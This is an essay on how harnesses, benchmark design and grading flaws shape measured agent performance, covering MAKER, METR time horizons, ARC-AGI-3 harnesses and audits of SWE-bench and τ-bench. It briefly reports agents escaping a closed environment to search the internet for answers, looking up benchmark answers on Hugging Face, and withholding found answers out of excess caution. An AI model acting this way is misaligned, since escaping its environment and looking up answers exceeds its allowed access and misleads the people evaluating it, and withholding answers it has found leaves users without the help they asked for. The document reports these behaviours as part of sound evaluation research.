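If a model's own history makes errors more likely, a harness can start a new conversation for every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended thinking.

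Each call gave the model a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no long record of earlier moves. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call. When the researchers added disks in preliminary tests, the model's error rate per move stayed about the same.

Even one error in 1,000 moves would make a single attempt at the puzzle practically hopeless. MAKER therefore collected several answers for each move and accepted one when it was three votes ahead of every alternative. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right one wins by a lead of k votes with probability

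p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99.9%, the required lead makes an enormous difference:

| Required lead | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

This calculation assumes that the errors in different votes are independent. If the model gets a particular position wrong every time, voting can't correct the mistake. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times. Some moves in the full puzzle were still unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number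 of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Majority voting helped very little in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues left the history in view, so the same earlier mistakes could affect every vote. They also tried voting with two words per turn, but models without written reasoning could hardly handle two words at all, and a majority vote cannot help if the model seldom gives the right answer.

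MAKER shows that systems built with such models can get past the collapse at about eight disks, but not that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle alone. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, divided the work into single moves, and used software to keep track of the disks between calls. They chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They note that models often propose the same strategy unprompted, so supplying it probably helped little.

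Dividing up the work is harder to do in other tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi, the current position and the last move are enough to determine the next move, and software can easily check whether two answers match. Someone repairing a large program may need to remember why an earlier repair failed, and much of the work is deciding how to divide it.

### Measuring length in human time

Steps are hard to count and compare in ordinary work, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents attempt more than a hundred software tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, though the agent may work much faster.

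METR's idea of a long task is quite different from horizon length in steps. Adding up 2,000 numbers would not count as a long task for METR, because several people could each add up part of the list. Its long tasks are ones that people can't easily divide, such as finding a series of connected faults in a complex system.

Time horizons rose quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to be difficult for the model. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

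In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

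A time horizon does not show why agents fail, since tasks that take people longer are usually also harder. But METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, suggest that random slips are not the whole explanation. In six attempts at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been like a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the difference in results must therefore come from the tasks, some of which may require an ability that GPT-5 lacked or contain a flaw.

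The human times are also uncertain. By January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in these times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis. Equal multiples of human time also do not necessarily represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

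METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They have clear goals and automatic checks, and the people who set the human times were new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on research tasks inside two companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is a good reason not to treat a one-week horizon as a week of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from other capability scores and the companies' tasks were messier.

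## The same model run inside different software

MAKER got a small model to make a million correct moves because the harness, the software around the model, controlled the model's input at each step. A harness can also make a model perform worse by leaving out information the task requires. Researchers can measure both effects by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks. The best-documented case of 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence. One model's scores on the public games range from 13% to 95%, depending on the harness.

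### Games without stated rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by experiment what each key does and what counts as winning. The designers also avoided numbers, letters and familiar symbols. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

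Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them could finish. On this basis, the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person may not solve them all. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set, and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

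The score compares the number of actions that the agent and a person needed on first seeing a level:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

The human figure is the number of actions taken by a middling performer among the testers who finished the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%, at which point the foundation ends the run. Agents earn a little extra for beating the human figure, but no game can score above 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent loses no points for reasoning or running code, however long it takes.

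Because the score combines progress and speed, very different agents can get the same score. An agent that finishes only the first three of five levels, taking twice as many actions as the human, scores 6/15 × 25%, or 10%. An agent that finishes the whole game with about 3.2 times the human number of actions also scores 10%, even though it worked out every rule.

### Two settings and a tripled score

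When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The models had no tools. The prompt told them they were playing a game and should win, and the software carried each reply over to the next turn.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, still a strangely low score for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the company's researchers found when they looked at the runs. The model spent a long time on every move and made little progress. After each action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving a record of moves with brief notes. The model could see what it had done but not the plans or conclusions behind it, so it had to work out the game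 again at every turn. (OdysseyArena's harness removed earlier reasoning in the same way.)

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history holds at most 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for one of the longer levels, so a model could lose its first observations of a level before finishing it.

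OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the earlier reasoning in the conversation and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it grows too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

Deleting old turns helped models in the running-total task, where only the latest total mattered. In ARC-AGI-3, the current grid doesn't show what the model has learned about the rules by exploring, so deleting old turns removes that information. How much history a harness should delete therefore depends on the task.

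OpenAI does not report the gain from each setting separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the retained reasoning. Overall, the score on the public games roughly tripled. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) concludes that the harness raised the score about fivefold, but it compares 7.8% on the semi-private games with 38.3% on the public ones.

### From memory to a supplied strategy

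In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, also from July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented Schema, a harness that organises how the model approaches a game. The model first decides what the coloured cells represent, such as objects with certain properties. It then writes the game's rules as a program and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. When they match, the model can plan by trying out moves in the program without making them in the game.

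Schema scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8 or giving Sol more reasoning effort. They kept the better score for each game, so the reruns could raise both figures but not lower them.

In August, the developer Jeremy Berman ran Claude Opus 5 in a much plainer setup, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). The model had an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log file of the game so far, but no instructions about how to play and no code written for these games. It scored 96.2% on the public games. On its own initiative, it wrote 269 programs, including code to read the grid in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and working simulators of nine.

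GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same environment and used about three times as many actions. In 7 of its 25 sessions, it also tried to get around the task by using its tools to leave the closed environment and look for answers on the internet, which Opus 5 never did.

GPT-5.6 Sol has now played the same 25 public games in four kinds of software:

| Software | What the model has | Score |
|---|---|---|
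| Official harness, July | Past moves and brief notes, with the oldest deleted | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning and a summary of old history | 38.3% |
| Berman's coding environment | A log file and the ability to write and run programs | 73.7% |
| Schema | A procedure for turning the game into a program and planning in it | 95.4% |

The rows differ in more than the feature described, including in reasoning effort, so the difference between two scores does not measure the exact effect of a feature. But the differences are large enough to matter. From the official harness's results alone, someone might have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly learn a new game. With its memory restored, the model did much better but still missed most of the points. Schema's result suggests that a large part of the remaining shortfall came from a lack of method, since the model could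 write and use an accurate program of a game when the harness prompted it to.

It therefore matters whether a harness supports memory or supplies a strategy. Retained reasoning and compaction remove an obstacle without adding any information about games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Schema gives the model a method for investigating an unknown world, so part of the credit for its score belongs to the people who devised it. One test is whether the same software would help with an unrelated task. A record of earlier reasoning would also help an airline agent, but a procedure for simulating the world as a program would probably be less useful with a customer who keeps changing their mind.

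Berman's environment is somewhere in between. It is general software that programmers use every day, but it suits these games unusually well because they follow exact rules that a short program can reproduce. Opus 5 still had to come up with the idea of writing a simulator, whereas Schema's users would have been told to write one.

Other software gives the model more than a strategy. Bedi (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash read manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games, and Gemini scored 96%. This shows that the smaller model could follow good instructions, but it did not have to discover everything for itself. The foundation published an extreme case as a warning. This "harness" replays human moves and scores 100% on all the public games.

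But tools and memory don't help every agent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May result of only 5.2% on the public games for OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and code execution. Whatever the reason, a model has to use its notes and tools well to benefit from them.

Results from newer harnesses suggest that good memory may be enough for a strong model. One approach keeps the full history in a file outside the conversation and lets the agent retrieve the parts it needs. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses this approach and reports that it matched Schema and a similar harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. But competitors in the ARC Prize contest also changed many things besides memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.6% with an open model. Its agents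 saved reusable scripts, confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files that remained available when the conversation had to restart. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none of which was sufficient alone.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

By September, ARC Prize was running models in two harnesses it had chosen. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model select which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses a company's own features for managing the conversation. For OpenAI's models, it preserves their private reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversation histories.

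ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
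| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points. This is probably because the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes at every turn, and more thinking improves the reconstruction and may also improve the notes. Maximum effort also cost less, because the model needed fewer actions and so made fewer requests.

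With the adapter, extra effort made almost no difference, but a score of 98.4% leaves little room for improvement, so this doesn't show that thinking was unimportant. ARC Prize also runs each setting only once, so the differences between 98.4% and 99.9% may well be chance. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so compaction or some other part of the adapter presumably accounts for much of the gain.

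Astra could therefore play these games, and most of the points it lost in the standard harness were due to the conditions under which it played. But the model also mattered, although Constantin's title credits the harness with the whole score. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the same games, compared with Astra's 62.7%. When OpenAI gave Sol its earlier reasoning and compaction, Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games. The adapter helped Astra a great deal partly because Astra was a better player.

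ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Schema had required something similar of its models two months earlier. The technical report had predicted that strategies first supplied from outside a model would become part of later models' own abilities, because this had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which people first tried as an addition to a model and companies later built into the models themselves.

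It is also easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. Constantin notes that many reports, including one by the same news site, set this figure beside Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, which is still a large improvement.

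The gap between the harnesses has persisted. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), it did so with the adapter and scored 70.3% in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard results with 81.2%, slightly more than the 79% in November reports.

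GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by more than 20 points in the standard harness, but the two score almost the same with the adapters. Someone choosing between them for a product with good memory would learn little from the larger gap.

### A common harness or each company's own

The foundation originally planned to use no harness for official scores. It wanted to know how well a model handles a problem nobody has prepared it for, and it feared that scores from a harness built for the games would reflect its designers' intelligence. A team at Duke University built a harness that let Claude Opus 4.6 search its history with Python code. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to games their designers haven't seen.

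Two games are weak evidence for that conclusion. The test also showed that Opus 4.6 could solve a game on which its official score was zero, and searching one's own history is hardly specific to one game. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, whose team built the Duke harness, and her co-authors won the 2026 contest's best-paper prize with an approach that gives the model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

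The better argument for a common harness is that it makes models comparable. If every company supplies its own software, a higher score could come from the model or from software that manages the model's history better. When the preserved reasoning is unreadable, outsiders can't check what the software contributed. A common harness with no special features also prevents a company from adding help designed for the test.

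A harness that treats all models alike can still be unfair to some of them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a task, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions that they were not trained for and that ChatGPT users never encounter. A model trained to write everything important into its visible reply would lose much less. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its description of the harness explains the repeated work in the runs, and Astra's results with the adapter support that description.

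The foundation's own comparison with people is also an argument for allowing some form of memory. It likens a model taking the official test to a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games. That person has no outside help but remembers at each move what they were thinking at the last one.

ARC Prize now accepts results from both harnesses and reports them separately, labeled by harness. Its official testing policy says the two "answer different evaluation questions." It still gives models no code execution or web search by default. This seems like the right policy. The standard score measures what a model does when its visible notes are its main memory, which matters to a developer whose software works that way. The adapter score is closer to what the company's customers can expect. A large difference between the two is also useful because it shows that the model's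 lower score depends heavily on how the software handles its history.

ARC Prize has been less consistent about which games are harder. The technical report describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but the testing policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, 13.3% against 7.8%, which is the opposite of what the policy would suggest. The difference between an official score and a result on the public games therefore can't safely be attributed to the harness alone. For example, both the harness and the games changed between Opus 5's official 30.2% and Berman's 96.2%.

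### Nine models on nine benchmarks

Few other benchmarks come with scores from two harnesses. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) set out to make such comparisons routine. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier researchers had run four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

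Kapoor and colleagues' system starts the runs on hundreds of virtual machines and records every request and its cost. A researcher can replace the harness around each model, which they call a scaffold, without changing the benchmark. Most of the harnesses came from earlier work on individual benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a general one and used it on three benchmarks: reproducing published research, repairing software, and the airline tasks from τ-bench.

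Getting the runs to work revealed several ways software can change a score without anyone noticing. Harnesses sometimes failed silently, which made models look worse than they were. A widely used library for connecting to models did not at first support GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI removed an option from the interface for two of its models, which broke several harnesses. Two runs labelled with the same model may also have used different ones, because some companies replaced a model without changing its name, and resellers could offer versions with different numerical precision under one name.

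Kapoor and colleagues tested two Claude models with and without extended reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. Higher effort lowered accuracy in most cases, whereas Astra's results in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness improved with every increase in effort from medium upwards. The Claude models' high setting allowed only 4,096 tokens, about a sixteenth of what the models in the Apple puzzle study could write, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The result is a reason not to assume that more thinking always helps an agent, but it may not apply to current models.

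The researchers also had a language model inspect the records from four benchmarks. It found problems that the scores had hidden, some of which made agents look better than they were and others worse. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, and looked up the answer. A correct answer found this way is not evidence that the agent can do the task. In the airline tasks, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a serious mistake with a real customer even if the rest of the booking was right. Other researchers later found grading errors in the leaderboard as well.

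One of the harnesses for the airline tasks leaked data that the agent should not have had. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to exclude all of that harness's results. They could not have detected the leak from scores alone, because it looked like good performance.

The prompt caused a different problem in AssistantBench by telling agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 and some other models followed this instruction so strictly that they gave no answer even when they had found the right information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. This lowered their scores. Whether withholding an answer is a fault in the model depends on what the user wants. Someone booking a restaurant might prefer a probable answer to none, while someone checking the dose of a medicine might be glad that the agent held back.

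## Audits of tasks and scoring rules

The harness comparisons changed the software around the model but kept the same tasks and grader. If a reference answer is wrong, a better harness will not help, and a better model may not either. Researchers look for such faults by auditing the tasks and grader directly, often without running a model.

### How an audit proceeds

An auditor can start by doing the task by hand. For the Seattle booking, the auditor would use the agent's tools, follow the policy, book the 7 p.m. flight and submit the result to the grader. If the auditor can't finish, or finishes and scores 0, something in the test needs repair. Some test builders automate this step by storing a reference solution that a program can replay. A successful replay proves that a solution exists, but not that someone who has only the task description could find it.

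Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, generate new customer-service tasks and use hints to check whether each task contains enough information to be solved. They give a separate agent the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some values blanked out. The agent has to work out the order and recover the missing values while talking to the simulated customer. If it succeeds, the task probably contains enough information. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may be weak.

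Auditors also run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero.

A benchmark's grader also needs testing, to confirm that it accepts a correct answer in an unusual form, such as "19:00" for 7 p.m., and rejects a wrong answer that happens to contain the right words. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a program that runs the original scoring code of three benchmarks, including τ-bench, on submissions chosen by the auditor. The program makes no calls to a language model, and connecting it to τ-bench took only 196 lines of code, so builders could reasonably run such a check before release.

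Finally, an auditor compares the task description with the tests that grade the agent's work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis. One task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a string of characters, but the grader looks for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Another task tells the agent to analyse one file of heart recordings, while the reference solution reads a different file. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review.

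The tools can also be misleading. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, in which agents work with medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the software replies that the request "executed successfully", but no record changes, and the grader relies on that message. The builders chose this design and documented it, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. An agent that checked its work would presumably find the record unchanged and might try again.

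### Ten benchmarks and one checklist

Zhu and colleagues, who defined task validity and outcome validity, turned the two ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist has 43 items, but only those that suit a benchmark's type of grader apply to it.

| Part | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Task validity (10 items) | The prompt states the versions of the tools. Outside services stay available. The environment starts clean for each task and does not change after release. The agent cannot reach the answers. The reference answers are right and the tasks solvable. Someone has explained odd results in trial runs |
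| Outcome validity (20 items) | The grader accepts equivalent answers and rejects guesses, negated answers and lists of every possible answer. Software tests cover unusual inputs. A comparison of end states allows every correct state and notices unwanted changes. A model used as a judge has a measured accuracy |
| Reporting (13 items) | The builders publish the code, describe known flaws and their effect on scores, give confidence intervals, and report results for people and for trivial agents |

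The team applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven failed at least one check of task validity, seven failed at least one check of outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only Cybench, a cybersecurity test, passed every check of both task and outcome validity.

These counts give equal weight to small and large flaws, so the measured effects on scores are more informative. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning work, is among the seven with a task flaw only because its prompt does not state the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, is also among the seven, and an agent could get a perfect score on it without solving anything.

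| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect that Zhu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent can pass by leaving the database alone | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| τ-bench, retail | The same | An agent that does nothing scores 6% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests try too few kinds of input | Share of correct programs 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable model as judge | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
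| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The WebArena judge accepted a wrong answer to a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, because 38% of them reward leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but their comparison agent, based on GPT-4o, scored only 35%, so its score cannot be 38 points too high. Since it scored lower than the agent that did nothing, the GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the tasks that reward inaction, probably by making changes that the policy forbids. These tasks therefore do test whether an agent can resist a customer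 who asks for a forbidden change. However, the grader gives the same score to an agent that looked up the fare rules and refused as to one that never opened the booking.

Pass^k, which measures consistency, makes this worse. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so it scores 38% no matter how many successes in a row are required. A better agent that sometimes makes mistakes can score lower.

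Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld (28%). This probably lowered the agent's score on the browser tasks by at most 28 points, since it would have had to solve all 13 to gain that much.

A high mark on the checklist is also weaker evidence of valid tasks than it seems. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and τ-bench both got full marks for task validity. SWE-bench Verified got them on the grounds that each task comes from a real bug with a real repair and must therefore be solvable. The marks for τ-bench were based on its builders' own account of how they verified the tasks. Yet Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench's original airline tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The checklist is good at showing whether builders took sensible precautions, but someone has to inspect the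 tasks themselves to find wrong answer keys.

### The tasks that models kept failing

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives the model a description of a bug in an open-source project and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. The set dates from 2024, when three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks and OpenAI kept 500.

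By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

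The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original repair that the description never mentions. For example, one set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails at once. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for features that nobody had asked for. One of these tasks came from a repair that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but its description covers only one. The other seven had various problems.

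The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them, and unfair tests are bound to be common in such a group. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 in SWE-bench Verified, but the 59.4% is likely to be misquoted as the share of the whole benchmark that is broken.

The share of flawed tasks in the whole set could be higher, because OpenAI did not examine the other 362 tasks. Unfair tests are probably rare among them, since o3 passed them consistently. But lenient tests should be more common among them, because a task that accepts bad repairs looks easy. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found insufficient tests in about 5% of SWE-bench Verified. In one case, a plotting library mishandled missing data, and the test covered only points that lacked both coordinates. A repair that raised an error when only one coordinate was missing still passed.

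GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the unfair tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

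A narrow test therefore fails a model that works only from the description but passes one that has seen the answer. Neither failure nor success on such a task is good evidence of how well a model reasons. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

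This time, OpenAI started from the whole public set of 731 tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 200 broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review judged 249 broken. OpenAI divides these numbers by all 731 tasks, which gives 27.4% and 34.1%, or about 30%. Because these are shares of the whole set, they should be compared with the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4%.

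The estimate could be too low or too high. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks a deeper review, so the count omits any faults the filter missed. The engineers saw only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of them. This could mean that the filter was excellent or that people readily find fault with a task they have been asked to check. Including some unflagged tasks in the engineers' review would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

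Models can also pass tasks that were judged broken. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks. Even if all 144 were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, and at least 105 of the engineers' 249. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, this was the main problem that engineers named most often. That is too few to explain all 105 passes, so the model probably guessed or remembered some of the unstated requirements.

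This helps to reconcile OpenAI's estimate with a lower one. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests. If we leave out the tasks where OpenAI's reviewers mainly complained of weak tests, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tasks that its models fail. Its reviewers did report lenient tests, which make models look better, but outsiders can't check the individual verdicts. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing its findings without the labels for each task, and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, a benchmark's results would come with its audit findings, the hidden requirements of its tests, and a second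 score on any cleaner subset. This seems a modest request, since the labels already exist and would let anyone recalculate a published score without the broken tasks.

### Audits by language models

Reviews of this kind take a lot of skilled labour, and experts can miss faults in their own tasks because they take their assumptions for granted. Several teams therefore use language models as auditors.

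Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading code and environment description in one prompt. The model looks for contradictions between them and has to cite evidence for each finding. In ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including the drug names and the wrong file. On 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had separately corrected, five models together found 20 of the 24 known problems. Auditing these 50 tasks cost less than $15.

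The 2026 paper *AgentSuite* describes COBA, which combines fixed rules with a model's review to find mismatches between the user's request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring. The paper reports that COBA's judgments closely match those of expert reviewers and that flawed tasks can change the results of model comparisons.

We need to know how many of an auditor's alarms are false as well as how many faults it finds, because an auditor that flagged every task would find every fault. The best figures come from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), which used an agent that can open files and run commands as its auditor. The agent reported a major problem in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor problems in another 15.1%. The rate of reported major problems was 20.6% for tests of agents and tool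 use and 14.1% for coding tests.

The most convincing check used Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Its maintainers had proposed repairs for 21 distinct problems in the tasks. The auditor found 14 exactly and three more in part. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had left alone. Wang and colleagues examined seven of these by hand and judged 8 of the 11 alarms correct.

They also reviewed samples of alarms from other benchmarks:

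| Alarms reviewed | Number | Correct | Correct or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, from the task files alone | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, from the task files alone | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, SWE-bench Verified, using records of runs | 25 | 92% | 96% |

When the auditor reads only the task files, about one in eleven of the major problems it flags is wrong, and about one in four is wrong or only partly right. If the same held for every benchmark, the 25.7% would fall to between 19% and 23%. This correction is rough because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, while the highest rates were in medical and safety tests.

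Records of runs revealed problems that the files did not, such as a tool that failed silently. Using the files alone, the auditor rated as major only about half of the major problems it found with the records. An audit before release, when no runs exist yet, will therefore miss many problems.

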